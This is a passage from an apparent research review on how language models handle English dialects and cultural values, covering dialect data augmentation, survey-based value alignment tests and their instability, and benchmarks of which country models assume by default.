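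The remedy that takes the least work is to convert existing data with rules. Multi-VALUE, a system by Ziems and colleagues, does this for 50 varieties of English, using grammatical features that linguists have described. A rule might delete "is", as in the question about the iPhone PIN. A developer could convert the prompts in an instruction dataset and leave the reference answers unchanged, so that the model learns to give the same answer to both versions. Converting the answers as well would teach the model to write the dialect, which is a different goal.

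However, rules miss many of the changes that speakers make. When Lin and colleagues used rules to add features of African American English to their problems, accuracy fell less than it did on versions written by speakers. The speakers had also changed whole phrases, such as writing "wrap it up" where the original asked for an encoded answer. A model trained on rule-made text might therefore do well on tests made with the same rules but poorly with real users. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds that earlier attempts to train on dialect examples sometimes reduced accuracy in standard English.

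Data written by dialect speakers avoids this problem but is slow to collect. ReDial needed 13 writers and several rounds of checks to produce about 1,200 problems, which is enough for a test but small for a training set. Lin and colleagues did not train on it, citing the difficulty of gathering dialect data.

Tweets are more plentiful, and the audit of six models also reports training each one on the tweets' dialect endings, using a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. This raised the share of cases in which a model chose a dialect ending after a dialect beginning by 6 to 12 points. Activation steering raised it by 18 to 24 points without any training. This method averages the difference between a model's internal states for dialect and standard text, then adds that difference while the model runs. Scores on general knowledge and maths barely changed. The models still chose the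 standard ending in 34% to 50% of cases.

Fine-tuning has had less success against prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the scores it had given its standard English version. When the model later compared tweets side by side, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. It is also unclear how much the training method matters. *DiaLLM* (2026) compares SFT with DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods for Australian and Indian English, and most scores are within a few points of one another.

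### Whether to reply in the user's dialect

People disagree about whether a chatbot should write Jamaican English, though few dispute that it should understand it. Those in favour point out that a reply in standard English can suggest that the user's own English was a mistake, particularly when the model is editing or continuing the user's text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Mire and colleagues cite other studies in which speakers described the extra work of switching to standard English to get good results. One Nigerian in Fleisig and colleagues' study was pleased that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me".

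Other speakers in the same study disliked the imitations. An African American participant was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect, and a Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated Singlish embarrassing. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the user's style, participants also rated its replies 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse for comprehension of the message. They rated GPT-4's imitations better for comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but 18% more stereotyping.

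Better models might solve the problem of bad imitation. Three native speakers compared 200 continuations from the steering experiment without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered version more natural in 63% of cases and the original in 11%, and they called the steered version exaggerated much less often. The three were members of the research team, so a test with outside raters would be more convincing.

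Even a perfect imitation of a dialect would not satisfy everyone. Mire and colleagues warn of appropriation, in which a company uses a community's speech without understanding what it means to that community, and of surveillance by systems that understand the dialect better. They also cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. Customers might well feel mocked if a bank's chatbot suddenly adopted their slang.

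The strongest reason to keep the user's dialect is that the text is their own. Someone who asks for help shortening a message to a cousin probably wants it to still sound like them. For an answer about online fraud, standard English is usually a safer default, if the model has understood the question and switches when asked. This fits research, also cited in the audit, in which Black users wanted to decide when a model uses African American English. Offering that choice requires a model that can write the dialect well, and a reward model that scores standard replies higher would train it away from using the dialect.

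## Survey tests of whose values models express

A model can reply in the user's dialect and still express values more typical of another country. To test for this, researchers usually give the model questions from international surveys and check which country's respondents gave the most similar answers. The human data are reliable. The World Values Survey, for example, questions a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country about subjects such as religion, abortion and trust in strangers. The model's answers are less reliable because they can change with the order of the options or the tone of the prompt.

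In most of these tests, models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Researchers disagree mainly about what else the tests can establish.

### A similarity score

The best-known collection of questions is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled at Anthropic. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and from the international surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The similarity between a model and a country is the average, over all the questions, of

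1 − D(P, Q)

where P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's set of shares, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i) )

Here M_i is the midpoint between P_i and Q_i. One sum measures how far P_i is from M_i, and the other does the same for Q_i. The formula averages the two sums and takes the square root. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 when P_i and Q_i match and 1 when they have no option in common.

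One of the questions is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. For a simple two-option calculation, suppose that everyone else chose democracy. The midpoint between the model and the Americans is then 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The sums are 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. Their average is 0.206, and the square root of that is 0.454. Subtracting this from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55 between the model and the Americans.

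| Comparison | Average of the two sums | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and Americans | 0.206 | 0.454 | 0.55 |
| Model and Russians | 0.603 | 0.776 | 0.22 |
| Americans and Russians | 0.140 | 0.375 | 0.63 |

On this question, the model's answers are closer to Americans' than to Russians', but Americans' answers are closer to Russians' than to the model's. The country ranked most similar to a model can therefore still not be very similar to it.

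The score also penalises confidence. A model that gave each option 50% would score higher with both groups, at 0.92 with Americans and 0.70 with Russians, even though it favoured neither option. A new model may therefore score higher than an old one only because it spreads its probability more evenly across the options.

### The early results

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic chatbot, which had gone through RLHF and further training on a written list of principles. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of its human feedback came from North Americans.

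In the same year, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, treating GPT roughly as if it were a country, and compared its answers on 262 items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

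They then compared how well GPT's answers matched those of 49 nations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so the match tended to be worse for more distant nations. The match was also closely related to wealth, with a correlation of 0.85 with logged GDP per person. Countries culturally close to the United States tend to be rich, so these correlations can't show whether GPT resembles Americans in particular or people in rich countries generally.

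One of their tests asked for word pairings rather than opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard, because both are hair, and others pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair words by category, as in the first case. GPT did too, and its answers over 20 such sets were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from a tendency to give liberal answers to political questions.

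The most influential study is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023; final version 2024). It used the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which political scientists place countries according to ten survey questions. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and calculated each model's position on the map as if it were a country. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged over ten prompt wordings, with phrases such as "an average human being" and "a world citizen", to reduce the influence of any one prompt.

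All five models were near English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The countries nearest GPT-4 included New Zealand and Australia, and those nearest GPT-3.5 included Sweden and Norway. Tao and colleagues list the three nearest countries for each of the four newer models, and the United States is not among them. It is therefore fair to call these results Western, but not specifically American.

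### Telling the model which country to answer for

Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting. They told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, and measured the distance to that country again. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For the three newest models, the method reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of the 107 countries and territories, and left it unchanged or increased it for the rest.

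| Country or territory | Distance from GPT-4o by default | Distance with cultural prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Four of the five places where GPT-4o's match worsened most when the prompt mentioned them were European, and it had matched those four well by default. Some of these failures matter less than they seem to. The default match for Finland was already nearly as close as possible, so a Finnish user would have been better off not mentioning Finland. Taiwan's case is more serious because GPT-4o matched it poorly to begin with.

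One likely reason for such failures is that models exaggerate how a country's views differ from others. Durmus and colleagues asked their chatbot whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Its default answer was too liberal for either the United States or Russia, giving "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% when about 31% of people in both countries chose it. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the chatbot gave a stereotyped answer. The probability rose to 73.9%, and the chatbot explained that Russians hold traditional family values. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it.

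Models can also make the opposite mistake of understating the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) measured six cultural dimensions and found that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of nearly every scale and far from the survey data. A country whose survey results are near the middle will then look well represented, whether or not the model has learned anything about it. To correct for this, the study's measure also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country are from the global average.

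### Why fluency is not enough

Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish to test whether people could get locally suitable answers by writing in their own language. The answers did not move closer to those of the languages' speakers, and the Russian ones still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion. One question was whether a government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. In Turkish, the chatbot's answer favoured free speech, although 57% of people in Turkey had said that the government should be able to prevent such statements. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the chatbot gave the majority's view. It evidently had some information about Turkish opinion, but did not use it when the question was simply put in Turkish.

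Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether getting better at languages other than English is enough for models to reflect other countries' values. They tested three families of models, from Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. The prompts did not name a country. Another model labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The score was the share in favour after leaving out neutral replies, so seven in favour, one against and two neutral would give 7/8, or 0.875. They compared these scores with the share of each country's population in favour. A model matched a country well if its scores put the topics in a similar order of popularity.

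In all four languages, the Google Gemma models that did better on language benchmarks also matched the values of the language's speakers better. The other two families showed no consistent relationship. In an early version of the paper, Rystrøm and colleagues tested six models from Google and OpenAI and also compared how well their answers matched American and local values. Five of the six were closer to Americans than to the Dutch in Dutch, and three were closer to Americans than to Danes in Danish. None were closer to American values in Portuguese. This is better evidence of a specifically American lean than the Inglehart-Welzel map provides, but the lean clearly depends on the language.

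A model can write fluent Danish without expressing Danish values, because language benchmarks measure whether the Danish is correct, and correct Danish can express any opinion, including the American ones in a well-translated training set. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skills may help only up to a point, by improving a weak model's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. That could explain why the Gemma models, which range from small to medium-sized, improved more consistently than OpenAI's, though nobody has tested this directly.

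Even the best matches between models and populations were poor, with correlations of around 0.4 in the early version, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95. Noise was part of the problem, since models answered repeated questions less consistently than comparable samples of people did. A model's consistency predicted its match with a population better than its language skills did.

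Newer models have a similar problem with facts. *MSQA* (2026), which tested knowledge rather than values, gave 21 leading models 1,064 questions that came from 11 language groups instead of being translated from English. It found that strong multilingual performance could hide large gaps in cultural knowledge.

### Unstable answers

The strongest criticism of survey tests is that a model may not have stable values for them to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its text.

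These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference is small, since the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one step on a four-point scale. But a test of which country a model resembles has to detect differences of that size, so the criticism is serious.

Durmus and colleagues had also shuffled the options, and their main conclusions stayed largely the same. The two results may be compatible. If a model tends to favour the first option, reversing every scale pushes all its answers in one direction, while random shuffling spreads the effect over different answers. Durmus and colleagues also asked the coarser question of which countries were most similar overall.

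The results of these tests can depend heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar ranking of countries when they forced GPT-4o to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that in every comparison. The forced choices may still be informative about, for example, a system that has to pick one of two applicants. But they are poor evidence that GPT-4o would rank nationalities if it had an alternative.

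Khan and colleagues were less optimistic about cultural prompting than Tao and colleagues. When they told models to answer as people from 15 countries, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts that a program had optimised with examples of real survey answers reduced this to about twice. One reason for the difference may be that Tao and colleagues compressed ten answers into two coordinates. A model's answers can place it near Jordan on such a map and still differ from Jordanians' answers to many of the questions. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how robust survey tests are and decide on their methods in advance, but not that the tests are worthless.

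### Whether the questionnaire creates the Western cluster

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, August 2026) repeated the map study with 12 models from the United States, Europe and China, including one built for Arabic. It put the ten questions to each model in 30 versions, combining ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). It also repeated one version with ten random seeds, which change the randomness in a model's output.

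For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(spread across seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

Mistral 7B, for instance, rated how important God is in its life from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across prompts, while the average answers of the different models had a standard deviation of 1.90. The ratio of noise to differences between models is therefore (2.26 + 3.74)/1.90, or 3.16. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, which was the case for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored (42%). Tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

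Still, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map. The table lists eight of them. Higher numbers mean more self-expressive and more secular values.

| Model | Origin | Self-expression | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
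| Mistral 7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |

Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the average position of the ten models was only 0.39 units from the one that Tao and colleagues had found for GPT models. But the individual models lean in the same direction without forming much of a cluster. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 3B are about 7 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the original study. A test of 25 newer models by The Economist seems to have found the same pattern. According to a blog post by Tunguz, most were in the self-expression half but surprisingly far apart, though the two furthest in that direction, one from Google and the other a Chinese Qwen model, were close together.

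Tao and colleagues had suggested the make-up of the training data as one possible cause of the Western lean. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that, if so, models trained for other populations should move towards those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models, which had a lot of Chinese training data, all stayed on the self-expression side, and their positions did not change consistently with size. AceGPT-7B, the Arabic model that the CIDAR researchers had used as their base, couldn't be placed because it did not answer the question about pride in its nationality in any of the 30 versions. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, the model landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They conclude that the Western lean may come less from the training data than from the test, which consists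 of ten questions in English.

The AceGPT evidence is weak because a missing result can't show much about training data. Even the illustrative position, about 0.5 on the self-expression axis, could support the opposite conclusion, since it would make AceGPT the least self-expressive of all the models and so move it somewhat away from the West, though not towards Arab countries. AceGPT also gave usable answers to the question about God in only four of the 30 versions. Its Arabic training was added to LLaMA, which Meta had trained mainly on English text.

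The Qwen2.5 evidence is better but not decisive. Two of the three models were more secular than any American or European model in the test, so their origin may have mattered on the other axis. But a Chinese developer can train on English web pages or on answers written by American models, so a company's location is not a reliable guide to its training data, as with the datasets in the provenance audits.

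Nguyen and Ahmad also acknowledge that they asked every question in English, so they did not test the explanation they prefer. Other studies count against it. Durmus and colleagues found a Western lean with more than 2,500 questions and after translation into three languages, and Atari and colleagues found one in a word-pairing task. An English questionnaire may well strengthen the lean, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

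Refusals distort the results in a different way. In all 30 versions, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is, probably because of safety training. These questions are among those that best separate countries on the map, so survey tests will tend to lose some of their most useful answers as developers make models more cautious about contested subjects.

### Findings that hold up

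These criticisms don't undermine the finding that the models lean broadly Western. Random noise would make answers less consistent, but it wouldn't explain why they fall near Sweden rather than Jordan. Tone doesn't explain the lean either, because friendly and combative prompts both moved the models, on average, even further towards self-expression and secular values. The noise-to-signal ratio isn't evidence against the lean, because it compares noise with differences between models, not between countries. If every model leaned Western to the same degree, the models would differ very little and the ratio would be high.

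More precise claims are much less safe because they could easily depend on the prompt, such as the claim that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, or that one company's model is more Western than another's. Some evidence, mainly the Dutch and Danish results, suggests that models lean specifically towards American values, but several studies put them closer to northern Europe. Cultural prompting probably helps for most countries on average, but someone in Taiwan cannot assume that it has worked, and a better average can hide stereotyped answers to individual questions.

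Survey answers also don't show whether a model's cultural lean came from pretraining or from instruction tuning, and they may not predict the advice a model gives. Tao and colleagues note that people's survey answers correlate with what they do, but warn against assuming the same of models. A chatbot might rate family harmony as very important in a questionnaire and still tell Barkin's friend to consider cutting off the relatives.

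## Which country a model assumes when none is named

Researchers can find a model's default perspective more directly than with a survey by asking a question whose answer depends on the country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming one. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, an early study of this kind by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, found that GPT models often answered non-English questions with content from English-speaking culture. Two larger studies from 2026 also compare models before and after tuning. One found an American default, while in the other most models mentioned Japan more often than the United States.

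### Emergency numbers and stop signs

*Location Not Found* introduces LocQA, a test that researchers at Google built from 44 questions on topics such as currency, electric plugs and the legal drinking age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for the main countries where each language is spoken, which produced 2,156 answers across 49 locales. The translations could not reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, annotators used a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which refers only to Israel's parliament.

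The researchers put the questions to 32 models with no further instructions. Another model then checked which countries' answers appeared in each response, and its results matched those of human checkers on 92% of a sample of 80.

Simply counting American answers would be misleading, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. The US-bias score for a language is therefore

B_US = observed share − expected share

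The observed share is the proportion of questions whose response includes the American answer. The expected share is how often that answer would come up if each response gave the answer for one of the language's countries, picked at random for each question. The overall score is the average for the 11 languages other than English.

For a small example, suppose that people spoke Spanish only in Mexico and Spain, and that the test had four questions.

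| Question | American answer | Also correct in | Expected | Model's response | Includes American answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | Mexico and Spain | 1 | Octagon | Yes |
| Emergency number | 911 | Mexico | 0.5 | 911 | Yes |
| Currency | Dollar | Neither | 0 | Peso, euro or dollar | Yes |
| Phone code | +1 | Neither | 0 | +52 or +34 | No |

The expected share is 1.5/4, or 0.375, and the observed share is 3/4, or 0.75, so the bias is 0.375.

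The 32 models averaged 0.24, because American answers appeared in 50% of responses rather than the expected 26%. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The researchers also sorted the American content by type.

| Type | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer appears beside a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for a phone code, a model lists those of Korea, the US and Japan |
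| Selection: the model picks a local answer that matches the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it says 911, which is wrong in Spain |
| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US constitution |
| Framing: the model explains the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compares Spanish with English |

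The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong for the people likely to ask. Erasure is the serious failure, because the user gets nothing that applies locally. Intrusion is often only a nuisance, and the Korean example is a fairly sensible reply to someone whose location is unknown. The bias was largest for questions about government and infrastructure, at 0.30, and smallest for law, at 0.05, though only three questions covered law.

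LocQA also measures how models treat countries that share a language. Each country's score is its share of the matches in a model's answers divided by its share in the data, so a score of 1 means it is represented proportionally. In Spanish, models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Countries with larger populations tended to score higher, but a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher.

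Naming the country in the prompt did not remove the American answers entirely. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (r = 0.64).

### Tuned models list more answers

The researchers then compared about a dozen open base models with their tuned versions. They gave both versions the same three sample questions, about 2 + 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun, to show the format without hinting at a country. The tuned version had a higher US bias in every model family, but bias between countries sharing a language generally fell.

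*Location Not Found* proposes one explanation for both changes. Tuning teaches models to be helpful, so they list more possible answers. A longer list covers more of the countries where people speak the language, but it also tends to include the United States. The increase in answers listed correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). It correlated less strongly with the fall in bias between countries, and that correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.47).

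This is only a correlation across a few models, and something else about their training could have raised both numbers. The way the score is calculated may also explain part of it. In the example with Mexico and Spain, a model that correctly answered for both countries and never mentioned the United States would still include "octagon" and "911". Its observed share would be 0.5 and its bias 0.125. In the real Spanish data, the United States is one of the 20 locales, so a model that listed every valid answer would always include the American one, and it could score as more biased just because it was more thorough.

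That can't happen in Japanese, Italian, Hebrew or Hindi, which each have only one country in LocQA. Separate scores for those languages would show how much of the increase comes from unneeded American answers. Accuracy could also matter, since a base model that gets the facts wrong will rarely match any country's answer, including the American one. In the main test, 18.2% of tuned models' responses contained no answer the judge recognised, and models with fewer such responses had higher US bias. The ranking of the tuned models stayed similar without those responses, but this check did not cover base models.

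Telling tuned models to give exactly one answer would test the explanation more directly. If longer lists were the whole cause, the gap between base and tuned models should nearly disappear.

### "Choose yourself the place"

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) did ask models to choose one place, although with different questions. Its dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 open questions in 24 languages, covering 66 topics from family roles to trade. One question is "What values shape family life in region/place?" Each prompt ended with "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

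Most answers were about a country where the prompt's language is official, so a question in Greek usually got an answer about Greece. The table shows how often each model did this, followed by its mentions of Japan in languages other than Japanese and of the United States in languages other than English.

| Model | Country of the prompt's language | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
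| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan was ahead in five models and the United States in two, with a tie for Gemini. In total, Japan had 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518. This comparison favours Japan, because its total includes the English prompts, which produced by far the most mentions of Japan, while the American total excludes them. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782, and each country was ahead in 11 of the other 22 languages. "Obsessed" is therefore a little strong, though it is remarkable that the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in English and the United States 2,028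 times.

The preference also depended on the topic. The United States was ahead on geography and the economy, and Japan ranked only third or fourth on politics and history. Models chose Greece especially often for beliefs, China for politics and France for history.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, but they don't explain why it would favour Japan. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that Japan is an easy example of a distinctive culture that most readers know something about.

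In languages with little text online, models' answers were more often about countries where the language is official. The share was 83% in Assamese, compared with 31% in English. The number of different countries named correlated strongly with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Some of the apparent local focus could therefore reflect the limited range of countries models name in that language, rather than good adaptation to the user.

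### Where the concentration appears in training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also tested base and tuned models, but only in English. The OLMo models are the most useful of these because the Allen Institute for AI also releases the versions trained with SFT but not yet with preference tuning.

To measure how evenly a model spread its mentions, they used normalised entropy, which in its usual form is

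H = − (Σ_i p_i log p_i) / log n

where p_i is country i's share of the mentions and n is the number of countries named. A model that names four countries equally often scores 1. If it instead names eight, but gives one of them 65% of the mentions and each of the others 5%, it scores 0.64. It has named twice as many countries but is much more concentrated on one.

Something similar happened to OLMo.

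| Model and stage | Countries named | Entropy | Japan | United States | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 102 | 0.84 | 64 | 97 | 109 |
| After SFT | 151 | 0.63 | 130 | 520 | 252 |
| Final | 158 | 0.64 | 163 | 566 | 53 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 88 | 0.77 | 61 | 216 | 155 |
| After SFT | 151 | 0.65 | 361 | 390 | 33 |
| Final | 161 | 0.71 | 221 | 368 | 44 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 114 | 0.74 | 35 | 186 | 608 |
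| After SFT | 145 | 0.66 | 395 | 212 | 85 |
| Final | 124 | 0.64 | 478 | 171 | 41 |

In all three models, entropy fell at SFT even though the number of countries rose. Later training changed entropy less, but it reversed about half of the drop in the 32B model. This is good evidence that the concentration appears during SFT rather than preference tuning.

The country that SFT favoured varied between models, however. The smaller OLMo 2 model moved sharply towards the United States, while OLMo 3 moved towards Japan. The raw counts partly hide this, because OLMo 3's base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. Per 100 questions answered, OLMo 3's mentions of the United States fell from 26 to 17 after SFT, and its mentions of Japan rose from 5 to 32.

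Eight other pairs of base and tuned models, from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, show similar results. Average entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65 after tuning, though it rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B (0.70 to 0.71). Mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343 on average, but the base models also left far more questions without a usable answer. Per 100 questions answered, mentions of the United States stayed about level, at 28 before tuning and 26 after, while mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26. CROQ therefore provides good evidence that tuning makes models concentrate on fewer countries, but little evidence that it generally makes their answers in English more American.

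Even the finding about concentration is complicated, because the base models saw a different prompt. A base model may not follow an instruction to choose a place, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave it four worked examples first. Two were general-knowledge questions, and two were questions about religion whose answers began "I'll choose", followed by a country. They then discarded answers that merely repeated the example countries. Seeing two different countries chosen may have encouraged the base models to vary their own choices, and discarding answers removed some repetition that would have lowered their entropy.

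As a check, the researchers gave the base models' prompt to three tuned OLMo models. The United States and Japan remained prominent, although the two smaller models' answers changed more than the 32B model's. The prompt therefore can't explain all of the concentration, but it may have exaggerated the drop in entropy. LocQA's comparison is less open to this problem because both versions of each model were given the same examples.

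### Why one test finds America and the other Japan

The two tests allow different kinds of answer. In LocQA, a model can name several countries, and the American answer counts wherever it appears in the list. A CROQ prompt calls for one place, so a model answering in Korean will usually name Korea and not add an American answer. LocQA also counts only American answers and those for countries where people speak the language of the question. It wouldn't count Japan's phone code as a reply to a question in French.

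The answer format isn't a complete explanation, though. Wang and Suresh varied the format in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026). They gave seven models, four American and three Chinese, 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Mandarin. An annotator labelled which country each of the 2,520 answers was based on.

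Without further instructions, the American models used US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of all the answers in English used US rules. This restriction made the American default much more visible, the opposite of what one would expect from CROQ.

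The subject of the questions probably explains much of the difference. CROQ mostly covers culture, such as dances, food and festivals, and "choose a place" invites an interesting example. A model that picks Japan to illustrate family values isn't necessarily assuming that the user lives there, but a model that describes unemployment insurance in the US without naming the country is assuming an American user. LocQA and Wang and Suresh's test are therefore better guides to the default perspective, while CROQ mainly shows which countries models use as examples.

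In all three studies, the language of the prompt strongly affected which country's rules the model used. When the models Wang and Suresh tested had to give a single answer in Mandarin, 53.3% of the answers used mainland Chinese rules. The American models never used US rules in that condition, and the Chinese models did so in only 5.6% of cases. Every model, American or Chinese, was more likely to use US rules in English and Chinese rules in Mandarin. Applying Chinese rules to Mandarin prompts suits a user in Shanghai but not someone in California who prefers to write in Chinese. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers.

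These tests use questions chosen because the country matters, so they overstate how often the problem comes up. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) started instead from real requests for information in English. Without web search, about 9% of answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini 3.1 model assumed an American setting when the user had given no location. Search doesn't help much if the model looks up American rules, and with search the overall figure rose to about 13%, although Gemini's fell.

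### Defaults in wording and word choice

A default can also show in what a model explains. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) treated the word "traditional" and explanations in brackets as signs of this. They had three models complete sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 countries and regions. The prompts covered eight topics, including food, music and clothing, with 100 completions for each combination.

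When a prompt about a neighbour gave no nationality, the completions overlapped most with those models had written for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic neighbours. Models often labelled food or clothes as "traditional", named the culture or added an explanation when the neighbour was from an African, Middle Eastern or most Asian cultures, and did so less often for English-speaking and Nordic ones. A model might describe an Algerian neighbour's dinner as "traditional Algerian cuisine" or "harira (a rich lentil soup)". Nearly all of GPT-4's descriptions of clothes worn by neighbours from African and Muslim-majority countries and much of Asia included "traditional" or the name of the culture.

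The brackets are weak evidence of bias on their own, since many people reading in English would want to know what harira is. The word "traditional" is stronger evidence because it explains nothing. An Algerian neighbour may well wear jeans, and training answers that always put him in traditional dress would teach the next model to do the same. Li and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 and Mistral without alignment training because the chat versions did not give valid answers. Llama 2 also used such wording more for African and Asian cultures, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on post-training.

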